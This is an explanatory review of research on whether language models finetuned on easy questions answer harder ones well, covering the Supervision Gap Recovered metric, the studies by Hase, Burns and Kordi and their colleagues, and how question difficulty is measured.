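# Whether pretraining lets language models generalise beyond the difficulty of their finetuning data

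## What does it mean to generalise beyond the difficulty of the finetuning data?

Developers usually train a language model, a program that predicts text, in two broad stages. During pretraining, they adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next word well across a very large corpus of text. During finetuning, they train it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with correct answers. Easy-to-hard generalisation is how well the finetuned model answers hard test questions when every finetuning example was easier.

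Suppose someone finetunes a model on third-grade science questions, written for American children aged eight or nine, and then tests it on college questions in physics, chemistry, biology, mathematics and computer science. If the college score goes up even though the finetuning set contains no college material, the extra correct answers must come from something else. Pretraining is the obvious candidate, since a large corpus is likely to contain plenty of college-level text. Researchers disagree about how big such gains are and what explains them.

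### The stages of training

Pretraining uses far more data than finetuning. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models, with public data and code for every stage of training, that were pretrained on as many as 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Hase, Bansal and colleagues ran almost exactly the third-grade-to-college test in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), and most of their experiments used 160 training questions or fewer.

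A base model has been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions, so it may follow a question with another question instead of an answer. An instruct model is a base model that its developer has finetuned to follow instructions and answer questions. The distinction has blurred somewhat, as Ettinger and colleagues deliberately mixed instruction data and written-out reasoning into a late stage of training their base model. Which kind a study starts from still matters, because instruct models have already had a good deal of practice at answering questions and may have less to gain from easy ones. Hase and colleagues worked mainly with the base version of Llama-2-70b, a model with 70 billion weights, while Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) started from instruct models in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*.

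Finetuning comes in several forms. In supervised finetuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce given answers or worked solutions. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

Two other methods use less compute and don't change the model's weights. In-context learning means putting a few worked examples in the prompt before the test question. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a question. For a multiple-choice question, the probe scores each answer and picks the one with the highest score. Neither method is finetuning in the strict sense, but Hase and colleagues use the word for both, as well as for SFT.

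### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The statement that a model "generalises from third-grade to college questions" can mean any of these:

1. The finetuned model scores well on college questions.
2. Finetuning on third-grade questions raised its college score above the zero-shot baseline, which is its score before any finetuning and with no examples in the prompt.
3. Third-grade questions raised the college score nearly as much as college questions would have done.

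One test of the finetuned model is enough to find out whether it scores well. To find out whether finetuning on third-grade questions helped, researchers must also test the model before finetuning. To find out whether it helped as much as finetuning on college questions would have, they must finetune a second copy of the original model on an equal number of college questions and give it the same test.

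A strong model may do well on college questions without any finetuning, in which case finetuning on third-grade questions does not explain its score. Even if the model improves on its baseline, it may have learned little about the subject. Hase and colleagues tested Llama-2-70b on GSM8k, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems. It got 4.8% right with no worked examples in the prompt and 56.2% with eight. Eight examples are too few to teach arithmetic, so the model must have had most of the ability already, and the 4.8% baseline understated it.

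Average scores can also hide where generalisation stops. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) finetuned models from the GPT-4 family on easy chess puzzles, where the task is to find the best first move. Each puzzle had an Elo rating, a number that rises as more human players fail to solve it. The easiest training set only included puzzles rated up to 800. Across the full range of test puzzles, the finetuned models beat the zero-shot baseline on average. The benefit extended to puzzles harder than those in the training set, often up to ratings of 1500 or more, but on puzzles rated 2000 and above the models did about as well as the baseline or slightly worse.

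*Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that after SFT on relatively easy data, scores rose on easy test items but fell on harder ones, and the overall score dropped. So a study of easy-to-hard generalisation has to score the hard items separately.

### The Supervision Gap Recovered

Hase and colleagues turned the comparison between easy and hard training data into a single number, the Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR):

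SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

All three terms are scores on hard test items. "Easy" is the score after finetuning on easy data, "Hard" the score after finetuning on hard data, and "Unsupervised" the zero-shot baseline.

Suppose a model answers 40% of the college questions correctly before finetuning. It answers 52% after finetuning on third-grade questions, while a second copy finetuned on college questions answers 55%. The easy data added 12 points and the hard data added 15, so SGR is 12/15, or 80%. An SGR of 100% would mean that the third-grade questions were as useful as the college ones, and 0% would mean that they didn't help. Hase and colleagues mostly found values between 70% and 100%, but Kordi and colleagues later disputed this picture.

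The ratio is unstable when the denominator is small, that is, when hard data adds little. If the three scores are 40%, 42% and 43%, SGR is 2/3, or 67%. Chance could move the last score by a few points even though the gain from easy data stays the same. At 41%, SGR would be 200%. At 40% it would be undefined, because the denominator would be zero, and at 39% it would be minus 200%.

Chance variation of that size is common. The college test that Hase and colleagues used had 603 questions, and a score near 50% on a test of that length has a margin of error of about four points. They estimated SGR on that test at 97%, plus or minus 59 points. On the harder part of StrategyQA, a set of yes/no trivia questions that require combining several facts, their estimate was 72%, plus or minus 93 points. That interval runs from below zero to well above 100%, so easy data could be useless or better than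 hard data. Their estimate for grade-school science, which was based on 1,588 hard questions, was much more precise, at 96%, plus or minus 10 points.

A negative denominator can make SGR look like a success when both kinds of training did harm. If training on third-grade questions lowers the college score from 40% to 36%, and training on college questions lowers it to 35%, then SGR is (−4)/(−5), which is 80% again. The denominator can be negative in practice. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* describes SFT on small amounts of very difficult data that lowered scores at every level of test difficulty.

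The other weakness of the SGR is that it doesn't show how accurate the model is. Scores of 5%, 13% and 15% also give an SGR of 80%, so a model that fails 87% of the questions gets the same SGR as the model in the first example, which fails 48%. Similarly, on GSM8k problems with six or more reasoning steps, Hase and colleagues estimated an SGR of 79%, but accuracy stayed below 30% whether the examples in the prompt were easy, medium or hard.

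Burns and colleagues use a measure closely related to SGR, called "performance gap recovered". In their main experiments, a large model learns from a smaller model's labels, some of which are wrong. The ratio has the same form as SGR, but the baseline is the smaller model's score. Hase and colleagues object to that baseline because a large model with no finetuning can beat a small finetuned one by a wide margin, and the ratio would then count ability the large model already had as a gain from finetuning. Others have also had trouble with the denominator. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats the ratio as invalid wherever the small model outscores the supposed ceiling. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) uses test accuracy instead, because variations in the ratio offered no meaningful insight. Given these problems, an SGR is of little use without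 the three scores used to calculate it.

### What counts as difficult

The discussion so far depends on being able to sort questions into easy and hard. Researchers do this in three ways, and their choice affects what they find.

One way to measure difficulty is to rely on human judgement. School grade is the simplest scale. Hase and colleagues also used expert ratings, the type of thinking a question requires (such as recalling a fact or evaluating an argument), the number of reasoning steps in a human solution, and the length of the question and answer. These measures agreed poorly with one another, but models did worse on harder questions by nearly all of them. Chess puzzle ratings are more systematic, since they come from many attempts by many players. But Burns and colleagues warn that a puzzle's rating reflects its whole sequence of moves, while their models had to predict only the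 first. They also warn that what is easy for people may be hard for a model.

That last worry is a reason to estimate difficulty from models' own answers instead. Burns and colleagues did this for language tasks by finding the smallest model that answered a question correctly and kept doing so at larger sizes. Kordi and colleagues did it on a much larger scale, applying item response theory (IRT) to the answers of thousands of models from a public leaderboard. IRT is a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. In most cases, the resulting scores were only weakly related to human ratings. Two studies that measure difficulty differently can therefore disagree about easy-to-hard generalisation without either having made a mistake. A set of third-grade questions may well include some that are harder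 for models than the average college question, so training data that is easy by human ratings may be of mixed difficulty for models.

In the third approach, researchers generate problems by a rule that fixes how hard each one is, so they don't need ratings. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, generated word problems whose solutions take a known number of arithmetic operations. They pretrained a small model on problems with 2 to 10 operations and then tested it on problems with up to 20. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) uses input length as the measure of difficulty, training the model on short arithmetic or maze problems and then testing it on longer ones.

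Suppose a model is given a set of places connected by one-way roads, a starting place and a goal, and must name the next place on a route to the goal. Lookahead is the number of steps it has to search ahead to pick the right road. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) gives an equivalent example in words. Alice is a mammal, and the task is to prove that she can shiver. If she is a mammal, she has fur and is warm-blooded. If she has fur, she sheds. If she is warm-blooded, she can shiver. One step from the start there are two options, "has fur" and "is warm-blooded", and neither is the goal. The model has to search a second step to see which one leads to the goal, so the lookahead is 2.

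The exact definition has a twist. Let P be the path to the goal, and let S₁, S₂ and so on be the paths that leave the start in other directions and never meet P. The lookahead is then

L = min(|P|, maxᵢ |Sᵢ|)

where the bars stand for length. The minimum is there because a search can end in two ways: it reaches the goal, or every wrong branch comes to a dead end and the right one is left by elimination. In one experiment in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, a small model trained on lookaheads of up to 12 also coped with 13 and 14, but with nothing beyond that.

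Exact scales like these show how far beyond its training a model got, but each measures only one kind of difficulty. Lookahead, for example, is always 1 on a single chain of places with no side roads, so it doesn't capture the difficulty added by a longer chain. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) reports that large models handled such chains better than branching maps, but their accuracy still dropped quickly as the chains grew.

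Generated problems also keep the task the same while the difficulty changes, whereas the running example changes both. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) uses "easy-to-hard generalisation" in this strict sense, as when a model trains on three-step planning problems and is then tested on five-step ones. College chemistry has its own facts and vocabulary, and a model that has never seen them cannot work them out from third-grade questions about magnets and weather. A good result on college questions therefore depends partly on knowledge, while a good result on longer arithmetic depends mostly on applying a procedure for more steps, so the two results may have different explanations.

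### Why the question arose

Before large pretrained models, researchers had good reason to expect poor transfer from easy examples to hard ones. Some evidence came from curriculum learning, in which training starts with easy examples and moves on to harder ones. In *Curriculum Learning*, Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) trained a small network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. Their easy set contained only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. The network did best when it spent half of the training time on the easy shapes and then switched to the full variety. It did poorly when it trained on the easy shapes alone. They define a curriculum as always ending on the full target data, so easy examples serve as preparation for hard ones, not as a substitute.

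The same paper has a small exception. A simple classifier trained on 50 points had an error rate of 16.3% when all the points were easy, compared with 17.1% otherwise. But the paper counted a point as "difficult" if it fell on the wrong side of the ideal dividing line, which makes it closer to a misleading example than a demanding one.

The other line of evidence concerned compositional generalisation, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, trained networks from scratch to translate commands such as "jump around left twice" into sequences of actions. On a random sample of held-out commands, the best network got 99.8% right. When they instead trained on commands that needed up to 22 actions and tested on commands that needed 24 to 48, the best network got 20.8% right, even though the training set contained every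 word and modifier in the longer commands. For one network that they examined more closely, nearly all the successes were at the shortest of the new lengths.

The networks did even worse on a further test. They learned "jump" only on its own, but learned the other verbs both alone and in combinations such as "walk twice". A person who knows "jump" and "walk twice" can work out "jump twice" without being taught it, but the best network scored 1.2% on new combinations with "jump".

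High scores on hard questions after training on easy ones would therefore have seemed unlikely, but they would be very useful because correct labels for hard problems are scarce. Hase and colleagues point out that on some specialised physics problems, people who hold or are studying for a PhD get as many as 40% wrong. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) notes that answers to difficult reasoning problems are slow and expensive to collect, while answers to simple ones are easy to get. Burns and colleagues are concerned with how people could, in the longer term, train models on tasks too difficult for any person to check. If easy examples were enough, all of these problems would be less serious. However, the experiments cannot directly test tasks that nobody can check, because measuring accuracy requires questions whose answers somebody already knows.

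Hase and colleagues think their results differ from the older ones because models such as Llama-2-70b learned much more during pretraining. There are three main explanations for how pretraining would make the difference. Easy data may elicit abilities the model already has, so that a few simple questions are enough to get it to use them on hard ones. The pretraining text may already have contained the hard material, either as the test questions themselves or as human work at the same level, which is known as pretraining leakage. Or the model may combine simple skills to solve problems harder than any it has trained on.

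## How well do models finetuned on easy questions answer hard ones?

All three explanations assume that finetuning on easy questions helps with hard ones, so it matters how much. Most of the evidence for a large effect comes from Hase and colleagues, who cite less encouraging earlier results. In a 2020 study by Swabha Swayamdipta and others, BERT, an early pretrained model, did worse on commonsense questions when finetuned on easy data than when finetuned on hard data. In 2023, Yao Fu and others got better answers from GPT-3 models on StrategyQA and GSM8k when the examples in the prompt had more reasoning steps.

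### Sorting the questions

Hase and colleagues used four public datasets. ARC consists of science questions for American schoolchildren in third to eighth grade. For MMLU-STEM-5, they selected 1,143 high-school and 603 college questions in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and computer science from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. Both datasets are multiple-choice, and guessing would score 25%. StrategyQA has 2,290 yes/no questions. Answering whether Aristotle used a laptop, for example, requires one fact about Aristotle and another about laptops. Always giving the more common answer would score 53.9%.

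GSM8k is the only one of the four datasets that doesn't give answers to choose from. One of its hard problems, which has an eight-step solution, is to calculate what a man pays his driver in a year, given the distance to work, the number of working days, the price per mile and a monthly bonus.

Four of the seven difficulty measures had cut-offs that the researchers set by hand:

| Dataset | Measure | Easy | Medium | Hard |
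|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School grade | 3–5 | 6–7 | 8 |
| ARC | Expert rating | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ARC | Thinking required (1 = remembering, 5 = evaluating) | 1–2 | 3 | 4–5 |
| MMLU-STEM-5 | Level of education | High school | – | College |
| StrategyQA | Facts to combine | 1–2 | 3 | 4–5 |
| GSM8k | Steps in the solution | 2–3 | 4–5 | 6–11 |

The other three were question length, answer length, and a model-based measure called minimum description length. For each, the lowest 30% of questions counted as easy and the highest 30% as hard.

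To calculate minimum description length, the researchers trained each of four models with 7 or 8 billion weights on 5, 20, 80, 340 and then 900 examples. They averaged the probability the models gave to the correct answer across these stages. A question is hard on this measure if small models still give the right answer a low probability after a good deal of training. The small models represent people who cannot label the hardest questions, and the 70-billion-weight model represents a system that might be able to answer them.

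### How much training the models got

Hase and colleagues compared easy and hard training data separately for each measure of difficulty. Besides the Llama-2-70b base model, they tested the 7b and 13b versions, a chat version of the 70b model, and two models from other developers, Qwen-72b and Mixtral-8x7b.

The in-context learning prompts contained ten examples for ARC and MMLU-STEM-5, and eight for StrategyQA and GSM8k. Linear probes and QLoRA used 160 questions. QLoRA is a form of SFT that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. With 160 questions, it updated the added weights only about 12 times. For StrategyQA and GSM8k, the training examples usually included written-out reasoning as well as the answer.

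The training sets were this small because hard questions were scarce. The 603 college questions had to cover both training and testing, so using 160 for training left 443 for testing. The researchers ran each experiment five times with different random selections of training questions, and their margins of error account for chance variation in both the training and the test questions.

The score after training on hard data is meant to be the ceiling in SGR, but a model is unlikely to learn much college science from 160 questions. With thousands of college questions, the ceiling might be much higher and SGR much lower.

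Some evidence suggests that the training taught the models very little. When the training and test questions covered both high school and college, ten examples in the prompt raised the MMLU-STEM-5 score from 48.3% to 56.8%, while QLoRA, with sixteen times as many questions, raised it only to 52.8%. On ARC, ten examples gave 91.8% and QLoRA gave 89.5%. The study therefore compares a small amount of easy data with a small amount of hard data, and leaves open what a large amount of hard data would do.

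### The main results

These are the SGR estimates for Llama-2-70b with examples in the prompt, with 95% margins of error:

| Dataset and measure | SGR on hard questions | SGR on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, school grade | 96% ± 10 | 100% ± 9 |
| ARC, expert rating | 98% ± 36 | 96% ± 8 |
| ARC, thinking required | 100% ± 20 | 98% ± 8 |
| MMLU-STEM-5, level of education | 97% ± 59 | 100% ± 27 |
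| StrategyQA, facts to combine | 72% ± 93 | 87% ± 32 |
| GSM8k, steps in the solution | 79% ± 60 | 98% ± 39 |

Every SGR estimate is above 70%. For MMLU-STEM-5 and StrategyQA, however, the difference from zero misses the usual 0.05 significance threshold (p = 0.079 for both), although Hase and colleagues describe the results on hard questions as statistically significant.

The most precise estimates on hard questions are for ARC. For each of the three ARC measures in the table, accuracy on the hard questions varied by no more than 0.2 points between finetuning on easy, medium and hard examples. This is good evidence that eighth-grade examples had no advantage over third- to fifth-grade ones. But ARC was not very hard for Llama-2-70b, which got 85.9% of the questions right before any finetuning. That left little room for one kind of training data to beat another, so the results are weaker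 evidence about questions that the model finds difficult.

MMLU-STEM-5 is a better test in that respect because the model started below 50%. High-school examples worked about as well as college ones there. But the margin of error is much wider, and the researchers could not check whether the test questions were in the pretraining text.

Transfer looks weakest on StrategyQA and GSM8k, where questions take several steps to answer. Fu and others found that longer examples worked better on these same two datasets, so the two sets of results may be more similar than they first appear.

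GSM8k was also the exception under QLoRA. SGR stayed between 70% and 100% on the other three datasets, but easy data did noticeably worse than hard data on the hard GSM8k problems. Hase and colleagues point out that easy data was just as good when they tested on GSM8k problems of all difficulties, but this was because it did better on the easy and medium problems, which made up for the shortfall on the hard ones. Someone who wants a model to solve long problems would still be better off with long examples.

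Using a base model probably also raises SGR, because examples of any difficulty can show the model what kind of answer the prompt calls for. Suppose that seeing the task raises the score on hard questions by 30 points, and that hard examples add another 5 by helping with the subject itself. Easy examples that taught nothing about the subject would then get an SGR of 30/35, or 86%. This matters most for GSM8k, because the zero-shot score was under 5%. However, the researchers tested trivially simple examples as a control and concluded that showing the task format does not account for the whole gain.

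Three of the four datasets were also multiple choice. Choosing the right answer is easier than producing it, and a little finetuning may be enough to make a model better at choosing. Results were less favourable on the one dataset that required the model to produce an answer.

Model size made little difference on MMLU-STEM-5, where SGR was close to 100% for the 7b, 13b and 70b versions of Llama-2. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data*, his summary of the work for the research institute Ai2, Hase (2024) takes this as a sign that easy data will keep working as models become more capable. But the comparison covers only a tenfold range of sizes within one family, and even the 70b estimate has a margin of error of 59 points. A moderate trend in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed.

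### From third grade to college

High school and college questions are fairly close in difficulty, so Hase and colleagues widened the gap by training on third-grade or eighth-grade questions from ARC and testing on the college questions from MMLU-STEM-5. With examples in the prompt, SGR was 74% for training on eighth-grade questions and 57% for training on third-grade ones.

Finetuning on high-school questions gave 97% and finetuning on eighth-grade questions gave 74%, but the two sets differ in more than difficulty. The high-school questions come from the same collection as the college ones, while the eighth-grade questions come from another collection with a different style and choice of topics. Comparing eighth-grade with third-grade questions isolates difficulty better because both sets come from ARC.

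The drop from eighth-grade to third-grade examples is also small in absolute terms. Ten examples raised the overall score on MMLU-STEM-5 by 8.5 points. If college examples raised the score on the college questions by about the same amount, then eighth-grade examples added 6.3 points and third-grade examples added 4.9, a difference of about nine questions out of 603. The exact figures therefore deserve little weight, although the decline appeared with all three finetuning methods.

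This also explains how Hase can write that scores on college questions are "almost as good" after third-grade training, even though an SGR of 57% means that over two-fifths of the gain is missing. If the full gain is only eight or nine points, the missing part is only three or four points. Third-grade data is therefore impressive if you care about the final score, but less so if you want to know how much finetuning on easy data can contribute, since most of the score was there before finetuning.

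### When easy data is the better choice

Easy questions may be slightly less useful for training but still the better choice if they are cheaper or have fewer wrong labels. Hase and colleagues tested both possibilities with linear probes.

The cost experiment compared probes trained on easy questions with probes trained on hard ones, assuming that a hard question costs twice as much to collect. The training sets ranged from 10 to 320 questions and were matched by cost, so 40 easy questions were compared with 20 hard ones, for example. More often than not, the probes trained on easy questions scored higher on hard questions.

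The assumption about cost is fairly arbitrary. It is based on MMLU-STEM-5 having almost twice as many high-school questions as college ones, but the number of questions in a collection is a poor guide to their cost. The real cost ratio could be much higher in a field where only a few specialists can write or check the answers, which would favour easy data even more. The experiment does show that when SGR is close to 100%, easy data doesn't need to be hugely cheaper to be the better choice.

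The noise experiment mislabelled hard questions twice as often as easy ones. On MMLU-STEM-5, easy data was the better choice once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. Error rates like these are plausible. The paper cites estimates that experts get about 10% of MMLU questions wrong, and at least 28% of those in GPQA, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions.

*Guiding Through Complexity* (He, Yin and Peng, 2024) found the opposite in mathematics. It used GPT-4o-mini to break hard problems with worked solutions into two or three easier subtasks each. It then finetuned Llama-3-8B on either the full problems or the subtasks, after replacing some of the correct solutions with wrong ones. Finetuning on the full problems worked better even when 90% of their solutions ended in a wrong answer, compared with only 10% of the subtask solutions. The advantage was about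 11 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 16.9 points on a set of questions from China's college entrance exam.

The two results probably differ because wrong labels contain more useful information in one experiment than in the other. In the multiple-choice experiment, a wrong label only marks the wrong option as correct. A long solution with a wrong final answer may still have many sound steps, from which a model can learn how to approach the problem.

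He et al. compared training on solutions written by GPT-4o-mini with training on solutions written by Command-R. About 90% of the final answers were wrong in both sets, but Command-R made mistakes in a larger share of the steps. Training on Command-R's solutions gave a MATH score about 12 points lower than training on GPT-4o-mini's, and also lower than training on the subtasks.

The easy data also differed, since the subtasks were fragments of hard problems, whereas third-grade questions are complete. Before the comparison, the researchers had already finetuned the model on elementary and middle-school mathematics and on the easier levels of MATH, so it may have had little left to gain from more easy data. The case for easy data with clean labels is therefore stronger when the labels are just answers than when they are worked solutions.

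### The easy-to-hard experiments at OpenAI

Around the same time, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI ran their own easy-to-hard experiments, which they describe in an appendix. All the labels were correct, unlike in their main experiments.

Their chess experiment used far more data than any experiment in the study by Hase and colleagues. The rating limit for training puzzles ranged from 800 to 1300, and each training set contained 50,000 puzzles, except the one with the lowest limit, which contained 25,000. Finetuning did not improve performance on puzzles rated 2000 or more, whatever the limit. The zero-shot score was hard to beat because the pretraining data included games between players rated 1800 or higher.

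For language tasks, a question's difficulty was set by the smallest model that reliably answers it. For example, if only the second-smallest of four models gets a question wrong, the third-smallest sets the difficulty, because the smallest may have been right by luck. Models were trained on questions up to a given difficulty, with the same number of training questions at every limit, and were all tested on the same questions.

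Raising the limit on the difficulty of the training questions generally raised accuracy, although small models' accuracy began to fall once the questions became too difficult for them. Large models often did well even after training only on easy questions. Burns and colleagues still conclude that easy-to-hard generalisation is a real problem, even when all the labels are correct. Hase and colleagues are less cautious, describing this generalisation as "surprisingly strong".

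The groups disagree partly because they measured different things. This language experiment used test questions of all difficulties, so a higher score after training on harder questions could come from gains on medium questions as much as on hard ones.

The baselines also differ. In the chess experiment, Burns and colleagues use the zero-shot score, as Hase and colleagues do, and compare easy training with training on hard puzzles and on all puzzles. For the language tasks, they compare the easier training sets with an unrestricted one and describe no zero-shot comparison. On their charts, a model a few points short of unrestricted training looks like a partial failure, but the same shortfall could be an SGR of 90% if the zero-shot score was low enough.

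They also tried a third measure, in which GPT-4 judged which of two questions was easier. Training on the easiest 30% or 50% by this ranking worked very well. But they warn that the ranking may be noisy, which would have put some hard questions in the easy set and made the transfer look better than it was. GPT-4 also tended to rate longer questions as harder, although the extra context sometimes made them easier for small models.

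### Tests on newer models

Llama-2 dates from 2023, and nobody seems to have repeated either study exactly on a model from 2025 or 2026. Later researchers have asked similar questions but usually changed the finetuning method or the measure of difficulty as well as the model.

The experiment that comes closest to testing this is in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained linear probes on the base versions of Llama 3.1, using simple true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then applied the probes to much harder tasks, such as telling safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. With the 70b model, the probe scored a randomly chosen safe sequence above a randomly chosen malicious one 87% of the time, compared with 67% for the 8b model and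 50% for guessing. The 70b result is striking because spotting malicious commands is a very large jump from comparing numbers.

The same kind of probe failed when the data contained a strong distraction. On a set of political statements, the probe was meant to judge factual correctness, but its scores followed each statement's political leaning more closely than its truth. On GSM8k, adding a line to the prompt indicating that a character agreed with one of two proposed solutions lowered the accuracy of most of the methods the researchers tested by more than 10 points. Canavan and colleagues argue that standard test sets make easy-to-hard methods look better than they are because they rarely contain such distractions. If so, a high SGR on ARC or MMLU may not carry over to questions that do contain them.

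Two studies of RL on small models reach opposite conclusions. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) compares training on all five difficulty levels of MATH with training on levels 1 to 3 only. A model with 1.5 billion weights scored higher on the hard levels after training on the easier set (29.0% against 24.9% on level 4, and 14.9% against 12.5% on level 5). A model with 3 billion weights also did slightly better on level 4 after easy training (38.1% against 36.7%). Because the full set mixes easy and hard problems, these results don't show how well training on hard problems alone would have worked.

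*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) reports that Qwen3-4B improved more on ordinary test questions when the training subset was harder. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, the model trained on easy problems solved 33.3% of the questions at least once in eight attempts, the same as before training, and the model trained on hard problems solved 40.0%. However, the contest has only 15 questions, so the scores are five and six, and a difference of one question is far too small to show that hard training transfers better.

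*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) uses on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher model's feedback on them. Training on grade-school problems from GSM8k worked, as did training on problems rated above 8 on a difficulty scale from 1 to 9, but both generally did worse than training on a varied mixture.

*Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024) uses only SFT but divides the questions more finely, splitting GSM8k and a set of competition problems into seven difficulty bands each. It compares GPT-3.5 Turbo models finetuned on a single band with one finetuned on a random mixture. Relative to the mixture model, the single-band models did best on questions about as difficult as those they had trained on. This pattern was weaker for a small model pretrained on chess games and finetuned on chess puzzles.

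Kordi and colleagues come closest to repeating this experiment on newer models. They also used ARC and GSM8k, with instruct models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They divided each dataset into ten bands by difficulty and found that transfer was best between neighbouring bands. When the gap was wide, finetuned models sometimes scored below their zero-shot baseline.

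## Why do finer measurements of difficulty show less transfer?

Hase and colleagues found that easy data usually gives 70% to 100% of the gain from hard data. Kordi and colleagues found that easy data often gives little gain and sometimes does harm. They suspect the earlier results were too optimistic because they relied on human ratings and only two or three levels of difficulty. This probably explains part of the disagreement, but the two studies also started from different kinds of model and judged success in different ways.

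### How the Rasch model estimates difficulty

Kordi and colleagues used the simplest form of IRT, the Rasch model, which places the difficulty of questions and the ability of language models on the same scale. The probability that model j answers question i correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θⱼ − βᵢ)))

where θⱼ is the model's ability and βᵢ is the question's difficulty.

A model with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 1, an 88% chance at difficulty −1, and a 12% chance at difficulty 3. For a model with an ability of 0, the chances on the same questions are 27%, 73% and 5%. Each extra point of difficulty divides the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7.

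Kordi and colleagues estimated the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties by searching for the values that best explained which models had answered which questions correctly.

The Rasch model ranks questions in the same order as a simple count of wrong answers when every language model has answered every question. Kordi and colleagues used only this ranking to sort questions into bands, so their hardest band is essentially the 10% of questions with the most wrong answers.

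The Rasch model leaves out guessing. A model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right, but the formula lets its chances fall to zero. *Easy2Hard-Bench* uses a version with a guessing rate c:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−(θⱼ − βᵢ)))

With c at 25%, the 12% chance in the example becomes 34%. Kordi and colleagues tried this version and three with more parameters, but got strange results. The most complex one placed questions that no language model could answer in the middle of the difficulty scale. They went back to the simplest model, which at least places such questions at the hard end.

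A bigger simplification is the assumption that each model has only one ability. In a collection that covers both chemistry and history, a model may be good at one and bad at the other. With a single scale, the easy and hard bands may therefore differ in subject as well as difficulty, and either difference could cause poor transfer between them. BenchMIRT, a tool from Ai2, estimates several abilities at once, using results from 100 models on more than 34,000 questions.

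### What happened when models trained on one band

Kordi and colleagues took the models' answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that tested thousands of models on the same questions. They divided each of six datasets into ten equal bands:

| Dataset | Content | Questions | Models | Questions per band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 1,170 | 5,611 | 117 |
| GSM8k | Grade-school word problems | 1,319 | 5,870 | about 132 |
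| MATH | Competition problems, hardest level only | 1,324 | 4,437 | about 132 |
| MuSR | Puzzles set in long stories | 756 | 4,433 | about 76 |
| BBH | A mixture of reasoning tasks | 5,250 | 4,354 | 525 |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 12,032 | 4,359 | about 1,203 |

To check the scale, they tested two newer Qwen3 models, whose answers had not been used in the ranking. Both did worse as the bands got harder. The ranking also hardly changed when they recalculated it from a random quarter of the models. The second check is weaker than it looks, because a random quarter has the same mix of models as the whole. Many models on such a leaderboard are variants of a few base models, so they are likely to share mistakes.

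The finetuning experiments used four instruct models from the Qwen 2.5 family, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, and three from the Llama 3 family, with 1 to 8 billion. For each dataset, the researchers finetuned ten copies of each model, one per band, and tested every copy on the other nine bands. They trained all the weights with SFT and went through the training questions five times. The result for each pair of bands is the change from the zero-shot baseline.

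Gains generally shrank with distance from the training band in both directions, but the datasets differed a good deal:

- On MMLU-Pro, models finetuned on the easiest band did well on nearby easy bands, but their performance dropped quickly in the harder half of the scale.
- On BBH, finetuning on the hardest bands lowered scores on easy questions.
- On GSM8k, the Qwen models showed moderate transfer, but the Llama models showed none for most bands.
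- On ARC, finetuning changed almost nothing, whatever the training and test bands.

The ARC result is of a different kind from the others. If transfer weakens as the gap in difficulty grows, there should still be some between neighbouring bands. If even those show no gain, it is more likely that the models had nothing to learn from a little more school science.

The amount of training may also explain some of the differences between datasets. With eight questions per update and five passes through the data, training on a band of ARC takes about 73 weight updates, and training on a band of MMLU-Pro takes about 750. ARC's results might be more like MMLU-Pro's if its bands were ten times larger.

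BBH adds another complication because it is a collection of separate tasks. In one question from its easiest band, the model has to work out whether a short logical expression is true or false. If the hardest band consists mostly of other tasks, training on the easiest band and testing on the hardest changes the task as well as the difficulty.

Individual results are also noisy. A score near 50% on 117 questions has a margin of error of about nine points, compared with about three for a band of MMLU-Pro. The researchers used the same random seed throughout, so they apparently trained each copy only once. The overall pattern is more reliable than any single result because it appeared in both model families and at every size tested. The researchers expect it to hold for larger models too, but their largest has 14 billion weights, and most of Hase and colleagues' results come from a model five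 times that size.

### Do people and models find the same questions hard?

Kordi and colleagues compared their difficulty ranking with human-based measures using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Most of the correlations were between −0.3 and 0.3. These are some of the highest and lowest:

| Human-based measure | Dataset | Correlation with model difficulty |
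|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | MATH | 0.56 |
| Steps in the solution | GSM8k | 0.49 |
| Length of the question | BBH | 0.42 |
| Steps in the solution | MATH | −0.08 |
| Length of the answer | MuSR | −0.13 |
| Length of the answer | MMLU-Pro | −0.28 |

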